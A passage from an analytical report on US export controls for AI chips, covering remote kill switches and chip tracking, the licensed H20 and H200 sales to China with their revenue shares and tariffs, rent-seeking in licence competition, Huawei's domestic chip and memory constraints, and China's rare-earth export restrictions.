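CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the Act itself forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Chipmakers remain free to add them. Congress could also go further later. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a second bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence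 before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have some grounds to suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote control.

A chip that the US government can disable is worth less to such a buyer. Let V be the value of an American chip over its lifetime and U the value of a rival chip at the same price that Washington can't disable. If d is the chance that Washington disables the American chip before it has done any useful work, and D is the damage from the interruption, the buyer prefers the American chip when

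(1 − d)V − dD > U, or d < (V − U) / (V + D)

Suppose V and D are both 100. If the rival chip is worth 60, the buyer will accept a risk of up to 20%. If the rival chip's value rises to 90, the limit falls to 5%. American companies therefore lose few sales because of an off-switch while their chips are far ahead, but they lose more as Chinese replacements improve. Switching suppliers also takes time and money, so some buyers would stay for a while after the risk passed their limit.

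A remote switch would also be an attractive target. Anyone who stole the keys used to approve licences could shut down data centres in many countries or demand money not to. A mistake at the licensing authority could also shut them down.

The rightful holder of a remote off switch could also abuse it. Today, if the US government wants to cut off a data centre in Malaysia, it needs help from the operator or from Malaysian officials, and they can refuse. With a switch, it would need only the few people who hold the keys. Removing most of the insiders who could break its control would make that control more stable, even if the government used the switch to threaten allies or punish opponents at home. Ansari considers the main obstacle to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept that one government could turn off their computers.

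### Sharing the switch

Petrie and colleagues propose licences that several governments would have to approve. Much depends on the voting rule, because chips with expiring licences stop working if nobody acts. Suppose five governments renew the licences each year, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing. If all five must sign, the chance that the chips stop is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

so adding governments has made the buyer's position worse than with one. If any three signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least three governments refuse, and the chance falls below 0.01%. Allies often act together, so the real risk would be higher.

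The majority rule protects buyers from one hostile government, but it also makes smuggled chips harder to disable. Choosing the governments is also difficult. China would have little reason to trust a group of American allies, and if it joined under a rule that let any member keep a licence active, it could protect its own smuggled chips. No prototype of shared approval exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Open questions include how to store the keys and what happens when a government doesn't respond.

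Other designs would limit what the controller learns. A location check could report only that a chip is in a permitted country. A protected area inside the chip could confirm that a training run stayed below a legal limit without revealing the model or its data. Petrie and colleagues also recommend publishing the designs for the security processor so that foreign experts can look for hidden functions. These measures address fears of spying better than fears of shutdown. Buyers would also still need to confirm that the chip they received matched the published design.

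### Chips already sold

A chipmaker cannot add hardware to existing chips, so for those it depends on software that the owner must agree to run. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it provides signed proof of identity only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that Nvidia could extend signed proof to Hopper. But a company that has smuggled H100s into China has no reason to install software that reports them.

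In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider tracking new chips a solvable problem, because so few plants make advanced chips. Finding old chips that are hidden is harder. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, and about 1.1 million more to China. Epoch AI located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. The 100,000 chips under Fleet Intelligence would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million.

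Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 758 H100s, enough to cross the threshold in BIS's remote-access rule, would use less than 1 megawatt.

Old chips matter less as newer ones arrive. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips in use when a tracking rule began would make up only about 6% of it after three years. For a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, an imperfect rule that starts soon may therefore be more useful than a secure off-switch that takes six or eight years.

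The shrinking share is less helpful if a safety policy aims to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden chips to fail before tracking new ones does, because more buildings could hold a dangerous cluster as the compute needed for one falls.

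## Selling licences for H20 and H200 chips to China

While Congress and chipmakers argued over how to track exported chips, the US government changed its mind about which chips China could buy. In 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue, and then allowed the much more powerful H200 for a larger share. These exceptions let Chinese buyers get the chips without evading the controls.

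### Two reversals in eight months

Nvidia had a large stock of H20s for Chinese customers when a new licence requirement stopped the sales in April 2025, and it wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. President Trump confirmed in August that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20%, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down.

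The arrangement raised little money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the three months to October 2025. The US government's share would have been $7.5 million.

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) put the H200 at almost ten times the export control limit on processing performance. Trump still refused to allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

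BIS turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists its main conditions:

- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
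- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

Under the 50% limit, a company that wants to send 600,000 chips to China must sell 1.2 million in the United States. If American customers switch from the H200 to newer chips, the limit will tighten without any change to the rule.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

The public knows how many licences BIS granted because a congressman published the records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced in November that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications by 11 May 2026. An approval doesn't show that a sale took place, and Mathur's *Nvidia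 and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records still marked several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped".

The committee emphasised that some buyers were on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. But only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew the listing, and restored it in June.

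Beijing also had to approve the chips and was slow to do so. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The table compares the figures for each stage.

| Stage | Number of chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | more than 3.4 million | Committee records |
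| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | Committee records |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | Two anonymous sources |
| Delivered to mainland companies | about 10,000 H200s each for several companies | One anonymous source |

The last two figures come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to October 2026, and less in the quarter before. If an H200 costs $30,000, Nvidia sold fewer than 160,000 chips over the two quarters, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of them as sold, or the sources may have exaggerated.

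On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping the H200 or other licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. The policy of case-by-case approval remains in force. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

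### How the government collects its share

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application. The government's 15% share of H20 revenue appeared to break both rules. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia would have been the obvious company to challenge the payment in court, but it might have lost the licences if it had won.

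For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that this route lets the government collect a 25% tariff. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States, so the government collects it even if Beijing then refuses to let the chips in.

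An import tariff is easier to defend, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports. Critics can reply that the chips enter the country only because the licence requires it, and that chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff is in effect a charge for permission to export. In 1998 the Supreme Court looked past the label on a harbour charge for exported cargo and struck it down as a tax, because it depended on the cargo's value and not on the service shippers received. A court might still treat the H200 tariff differently, because the chips come from Taiwan and the government taxes them when they enter the United States.

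If the tariff applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly sales, it raised about $600 million, roughly three times BIS's annual budget. But even if Chinese companies bought all 880,000 approved chips at $30,000 each, the tariff would raise only $6.6 billion, about a thousandth of annual federal spending. The money alone is therefore a weak reason for the government to relax the controls, and the sellers and buyers have far more to gain.

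### Why people compete for licences

When a government makes something scarce and then grants exceptions, whoever gets an exception earns a rent. In 1967, Gordon Tullock argued that his colleagues underestimated what such privileges cost society because they ignored the resources people spend lobbying for and against them. His colleagues treated the money that a monopoly or tariff takes from customers as a transfer, because one person gains what another loses. Tullock compared it to theft. The thief's gain may equal the victim's loss, but the thief also spends time and money on breaking in, and the victim pays for locks and police.

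Anne Krueger named the practice rent-seeking in 1974, in a study of import licences in India and Turkey. Indian officials allotted some imported materials by factory size, so companies enlarged their factories even when their existing machines stood idle. Krueger estimated that rents of various kinds came to about 7% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone came to about 15% of Turkey's in 1968. To treat these rents as waste, she had to assume that people would spend as much competing for them as they were worth.

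Tullock later described a contest in which people spend somewhat less. It uses the ratio formula from Hirshleifer's comparison with a decisiveness of 1, so each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one of n equal rivals for a prize worth R spends x, and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is

R × x / (x + Y) − x

A rival stops adding money when one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when RY / (x + Y)² = 1. Because the rivals are equal, Y is (n − 1)x, and each of them spends R(n − 1)/n². Together they spend

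R(n − 1)/n

With two rivals, the total is half the prize. With ten, it is 90%, although each spends only 9%.

Krueger's method gives a rough value for a licence to import H200s. She compared the domestic price of imported goods with the cost of importing them. CNA's source said a server with eight H200s sold for about $900,000 in mainland China by the end of October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. If the old price is close to what an authorised buyer pays, the gap is about $600,000 per server, or $75,000 per chip. Permission to import 10,000 chips would then be worth $750 million. Ten equal companies competing for it would together spend $675 million.

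Real spending is probably much lower. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, so they weren't competing for a single prize. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 chips out of about 950,000. The price gap would also shrink if more chips arrived. Beijing also helped create this rent, because chips that Washington had already approved were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission. Chinese companies may therefore have more reason to lobby their own government than the American one.

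### What lobbying figures can't prove

The best-documented lobbying was against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before they went to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove the act from the defence bill in 2025. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang said he did not know the details of the act.

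Banks's figure is a political opponent's claim, but even if it is right, the amount is tiny compared with what Nvidia stands to earn from the licences. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter. After a 25% tariff, and if the chips cost 30% of their price to make, the company keeps about $1.1 billion. Two equal rivals competing for that sum would each spend about $270 million, more than 50 times what Banks alleges. Economists have long noticed that companies spend much less on lobbying than the favours seem to be worth, a pattern they call the Tullock paradox.

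One explanation is that much of the effort never appears in lobbying reports. US companies must disclose their lobbying spending, but not how much goes to each issue, and the reports don't cover a chief executive's friendship with the president. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned in November 2026 over undisclosed affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed. Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return.

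Lobbying figures also can't show what caused a decision. Financial Express says the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, while CNA says it followed trade negotiations with China. The decision followed both, and either could have been enough to cause it. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China and failed, despite having the same lobbyists and access to Trump. Officials may also have agreed with Huang because they found his argument convincing.

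### The argument for keeping China dependent

Huang has argued for years that the United States gains by selling chips to China. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more bluntly in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

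The argument for selling the chips has three parts. Developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and they would have to rewrite and test much of that work to move to a Chinese chip. Every Chinese company that stays with Nvidia is also one fewer customer for Huawei, which needs sales and feedback to improve its chips. Finally, Nvidia can spend its Chinese profits on research that keeps it ahead.

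Research funding is currently the weakest of these reasons. The $2.4 billion of Chinese sales was only about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else. The argument would be stronger if Chinese companies could buy all they wanted. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the applications would have brought in about $100 billion.

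The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips is better, but it works only if China lets itself become dependent. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. Such a policy gives China American chips for the work its own chips do worst, while Huawei keeps a protected market as it improves its chips. Chinese developers may stop depending on American chips if domestic ones improve fast enough.

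### What the sales would do to the American lead

IFP opposed the H200 sales because it saw China's shortage of chips as the main American advantage. It expected Chinese factories to produce only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. Chinese companies would therefore buy everything Huawei could make, whether or not they could buy from Nvidia, and any H200s would add to China's compute without reducing its domestic production.

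IFP estimated how much of the AI compute made in 2026 each country would get. The result depends on the number format, because Blackwell chips can do some calculations with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits.

| Exports to China | US advantage with 8-bit numbers | US advantage if companies fully use 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
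| Unlimited H200 sales | 4.0 to 1.3 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

The ranges for unlimited sales reflect different assumptions about Chinese demand and chip supply. IFP had made a similar estimate for the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China. Unlimited sales would have cut the American advantage to 4.0 times in a cautious scenario and given China a 1.1-times advantage in an extreme one.

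China needs to buy fewer chips to narrow the American lead if factory capacity is limited. This example uses the 8-bit figures, with China making 1 unit of compute and the United States getting 21. If factories can make extra chips for China, it must buy 4.25 units to reduce the American advantage to 4 times (21/5.25 = 4). If each unit for China leaves one fewer for the United States, 3.4 units are enough (17.6/4.4 = 4). The rule against reducing American supply is meant to prevent this second case, but compliance would be hard to check because H200s and Blackwells use much of the same limited supply of memory and packaging.

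The H200 is older than Blackwell, but a buyer can make up for that by spending more. IFP estimated that a Chinese company would pay about 50% more than an American one for a training cluster with the same computing power, and expected the Chinese government to subsidise part of the difference.

IFP's figures are less useful for judging what has happened. The starting point of 21 to 49 times assumes no smuggling, although smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute. IFP also noted in December 2025 that Beijing had placed no restrictions on the H200, but Beijing then blocked most deliveries. The chip quantities can instead be compared with China's existing compute, which Epoch AI's estimates imply was roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the 880,000 approved chips would have increased China's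 compute by about 44%, and the 3.4 million that sellers asked for would have increased it by 170%. Nvidia's revenue implies fewer than 160,000 chips, an increase of less than 8%.

The sales have therefore done little so far to reduce the American lead, mainly because of the Chinese government's decisions. If China had let the approved chips in at once, they would have added more compute than Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled in by the end of 2025.

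### Can Washington commit itself?

Selling chips to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology works only if they believe the chips will remain available. Otherwise, they will invest in replacements. Denying them chips also depends on their expectations, because they may wait for the next exception if they doubt that the restrictions will last, and Nvidia will keep lobbying for one. The US government has repeatedly reversed its policy, which gives these companies less reason to believe that either sales or restrictions will continue.

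A restriction is unlikely to last many years if there is even a modest chance each year that the government relaxes it. If that chance is 20%, the restriction has a 33% chance of surviving five years (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of surviving ten. The US government relaxed its chip controls twice between July and December 2025. A later president can tighten them again but can't recover chips that have already arrived in China, although those chips matter less as they age.

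Officials can also prevent the government from tightening its controls. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Lutnick had stalled limits on Nvidia's sales to China that Trump had approved three times. Lutnick oversaw BIS, so his cooperation was essential. If the account is right, even a president who wants stricter controls may have to overcome resistance within his own cabinet.

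Trade talks create a similar problem. A restriction is useful in bargaining only if the US government is willing to lift it, and China has a reason to test that willingness at every summit. As the US government gains more from trading restrictions away, people will be less likely to believe that any particular restriction is permanent.

Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them by joint resolution. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2. That vote suggests that elections alone may not loosen controls, since both parties support restrictions. But a president can veto a joint resolution,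 so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted.

The version that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add to the defence bill would ban sales of chips comparable to Blackwell for at least 18 months, which means until at least about June 2028 if it became law that month. Trump has refused throughout to sell Blackwells to China, even while the government relaxed other limits. That refusal may have depended on Blackwell being new. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by late 2026, and Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. If the government treats a gap of two generations as safe, Blackwell will qualify in about 2027, while the ban is still in force.

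## China's own chips and its rare-earth restrictions

A Chinese company that expects to lose access to American chips has a reason to turn to a domestic supplier early, and China has subsidised its own chip industry. The Chinese government can also threaten to withhold materials that American companies need, and it has restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

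### How dependence becomes power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade so that its neighbours depended on it. Both sides gained from the trade, but a neighbour that relied heavily on Germany had more to lose if the trade stopped. Hirschman expected small countries to protect themselves by limiting the share of their trade with any one great power. He devised the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure the danger. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that few economics students learn he meant it for nations rather than firms.

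Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Payments, data and goods often pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments. US chip controls work in both ways, since BIS withholds chips and makes sellers collect records about who rents them.

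*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, argues that no supplier holds a chokepoint if a country can buy from several, although spreading purchases is somewhat less efficient. This defence is weaker when one government can influence all the suppliers. US rules, for example, restrict what all three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory may sell to China.

### The cost of losing a supplier

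Suppose a buyer spends a share s of its budget for some input on one supplier, which then cuts it off. The damage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the buyer can replace one source with another. In the model that trade economists commonly use, the unit cost of the input is

P = (a₁p₁^(1−σ) + … + aₙpₙ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

where each p is a supplier's price and each a reflects how useful its product is. A supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets, so losing it leaves 1 − s of that sum. The unit cost therefore rises by a factor of

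(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same expression for a country that loses the foreign supplies a dominant state controls. The table shows the factor for different values.

| Share of spending lost | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 85% | 44 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
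| 95% | 400 | 20 | 2.1 |

Losing half the supply doubles the cost if σ is 2, but raises it by only 19% if σ is 5. The last few percentage points of control matter far more than the rest. At σ = 2, a state that controls 95% of an input can do three times as much damage as one that controls 85%. A rival supplier with a small market share can therefore take away much of a dominant state's power.

The formula gives the cost after buyers have had time to adjust. Immediately after a cutoff they have fewer alternatives, so σ is lower. If σ rose from 1.5 to 5 as buyers adjusted, losing half the supply would at first quadruple the cost, which would eventually fall to 19% above its original level. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices. They may not if one small country loses access, but they will if all of China's AI companies turn to Huawei at once. Inc. Russia,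 a business site, reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

Even a cheap input can be dangerous to lose. Suppose a manufacturer spends 1% of its budget on a rare earth. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2, a cutoff raises its costs by about 1%. If σ is 1.01, the cutoff multiplies costs by 2.7, and if σ is 1 or less, production stops. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for the minerals used in chips barely affects the final product, so the real threat is losing them altogether.

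### Why targets build substitutes in advance

In the model of Clayton and colleagues, governments act before the dominant state makes any demand:

1. Each government decides how much to subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict foreign ones.
2. The dominant state demands money, trade restrictions or political concessions, and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses.
3. A company or government accepts if complying costs less than losing access.

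The dominant state can extract at most the difference between what the target earns with access and what it could earn without it. A target can narrow that gap by building a domestic alternative, even one too inefficient to choose otherwise. The dominant state wants to keep the gap wide, so it may subsidise its own exports to discourage others from building alternatives. The argument for selling China enough Nvidia chips to keep its developers dependent is similar.

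In a simple version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely from the dominant state's payment system, and all of them end up poorer than they would have been without any threats. The dominant state loses too, so it can gain by making a binding promise to demand less. US policy on chip sales has changed too often for Chinese buyers to rely on such a promise.

Clayton and colleagues also used language models to analyse what companies told investors, and found that Chinese firms had responded to US semiconductor controls by increasing research and development at home. These statements don't show that the research succeeded. In its 2017 AI plan, five years before the controls began, China had already identified hardware as a weakness, so the controls at most sped up an existing policy.

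Huawei's spending suggests that export controls did speed up China's effort to make its own chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In 2022 it had bought almost none.

### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

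Huawei's first substitutes for American chips were only partly Chinese. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from TSMC in violation of export controls. China also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The US announced its memory controls in December 2024, a month before companies had to comply. That gave China time to prepare, and Samsung shipped about 7 million of the stacks during that month.

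Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI article by Blablová and Rahman (2025), cites reports of only 200,000 in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Patel and colleagues consider the lower figure much too low, but a twofold disagreement about past production is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts.

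SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes most of the processors. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that its capacity for advanced chips would reach 45,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

Even so, Patel and colleagues expected memory, not processors, to limit Huawei in 2026. A 910C chip needs eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips. The Chinese government also seemed to see memory as the bottleneck, because in trade talks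 it asked Washington to relax the controls on memory, not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services.

Reports from September 2026 suggest that the shortage has continued, though production may have risen. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is more than half the number of 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected China to make with domestic memory in all of 2026, although DeepSeek has not said when the chips will arrive. Eric Xu of Huawei admitted serious shortages of AI chips, memory and optical parts, according to 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*. Huawei could therefore send only small test quantities to a few foreign countries. For now, the shortage limits China's ability to offer Malaysia or Singapore an alternative to American chips.

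China has advanced more slowly in lithography. SMIC relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Patel and colleagues note that ASML could still sell China DUV models good enough to make chips like the Ascend. Huawei is funding Chinese replacements, and a start-up it supports has built a prototype of an advanced DUV machine. Analysts cited by 田 expect that matching ASML in volume production will take several years. A Chinese DUV machine would still not replace the extreme ultraviolet machines, which China can't buy.

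### Counting chips and counting compute

Chinese vendors sold 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or about 41%, according to a count attributed to IDC, a market research firm. That would be their share of compute only if all the chips were equally fast. The table uses Blablová and Rahman's specifications, and its last column shows how many of each chip would match one B200.

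| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Chips needed to match a B200's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B (2022) | 376 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

According to Patel and colleagues, 653,000 of Huawei's 805,000 chips in 2025 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, together they were as fast as about 554,000 H100s or 244,000 B200s. Comparing chip counts with a company that bought only B200s would therefore overstate Huawei's output more than threefold.

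Within China, counting chips can understate Chinese vendors' share of computing power, because many of the Nvidia chips there are H20s. Huawei's 910C calculates roughly five times as fast as an H20, though the H20 has more memory bandwidth. The comparison with American companies matters more for the US lead than this comparison within China.

Peak speeds also leave out the work of making many chips run together. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them in systems it calls "supernodes". The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets* reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of these to over 370 customers. If each contained 384 chips, like an earlier Huawei system, they would hold more than 384,000, but Huawei has not said how many chips they contain.

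Software is another obstacle. Developers describe Huawei's programming tools, which appeared 12 years after Nvidia's, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei says 5,270 developers use its AI chip software each month. Its chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, argues that Nvidia's software matters less than it did two years ago because developers have new tools for training large models. But leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mostly to run finished models.

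### How far behind China may remain

Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. They expected Chinese chips to stay at least a generation behind, because China would have to improve its factories and software while foreign companies were also investing heavily. IFP's later estimate of Chinese chip production in 2026 is consistent with their conclusion.

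Others expect much faster growth. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Huawei plans to release a new generation of AI chips each year from 2027 to 2029, roughly doubling computing power each time. It has also moved the release of its Ascend 960DT chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year.

Both views could be right. Chinese vendors could win most of their home market because Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia out. Morgan Stanley forecasts that this market will be worth $96 billion in 2030, but Nvidia's data-centre business already earns more than that in a quarter. Faster chips alone wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia either. World sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Huawei would have to sell 25% more chips each year to keep its share, even if it doubled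 their speed every year.

A country can be far behind in total compute and still train a powerful model. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Ascend chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, 20 times what Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4. They doubt that this would produce a leading model, because dozens of developers share the chips, many chips are busy serving users, and large Huawei clusters have been inefficient. The Chinese government could solve the first problem by giving more chips to fewer companies. Making its own chips may therefore be enough for China to develop advanced AI despite efforts to prevent it, but not enough to catch up with countries trying to stay ahead.

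### China's rare-earth restrictions

While developing its own chips, China also restricted exports of minerals that other countries need. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. Many observers saw this as retaliation for new US limits on chip technology, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

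In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the new controls covered five more rare earths, some processing technology, and certain battery materials. They also applied to products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long used the same method to control foreign-made chips.

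Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year and promised general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. In return, the United States held back several tariffs, including an additional 100% tariff, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa por* (2026).

The suspension was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November China extended it by two months without giving details, as The Straits Times reports in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it extended the separate suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban. In early December the position was as follows:

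| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider controls, including on foreign-made products (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of such minerals to US military users | In force |

China has therefore kept its licensing system even during the truce. It can slow deliveries of some important materials without announcing a new restriction.

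The strength of this threat depends on how much of the supply China controls, and published figures differ. Exame puts China's share of the world's rare-earth refining capacity at about 70%. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation And Maintain Trade* (2026) puts its share at 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production. With σ at 2, a complete cutoff would raise the cost about 3-fold if China's share is 70% and 11-fold if it is 91%.

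Other countries could reduce that share. Akimitsu finds that deposits are spread more widely than refining for every mineral with reported reserves. Gallium isn't scarce either, and occurs in small amounts in aluminium ores all over the world. China's position comes from the plants it has built, which other countries can build too. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would "catch them" within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030.

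### Does mutual dependence limit control?

Clayton and colleagues assume a single dominant state whose targets can't threaten it in return, which doesn't describe the United States and China. In *International Power* (2025), the target can retaliate, so each side's leverage depends on how unequally the two depend on each other.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) gives a simple formula for the result. Suppose China cuts off rare earths. If L₁ is the political pressure that the shortage creates on the US government, and L₂ is the pressure on China from its own losses, the two sides settle when the United States makes a concession worth

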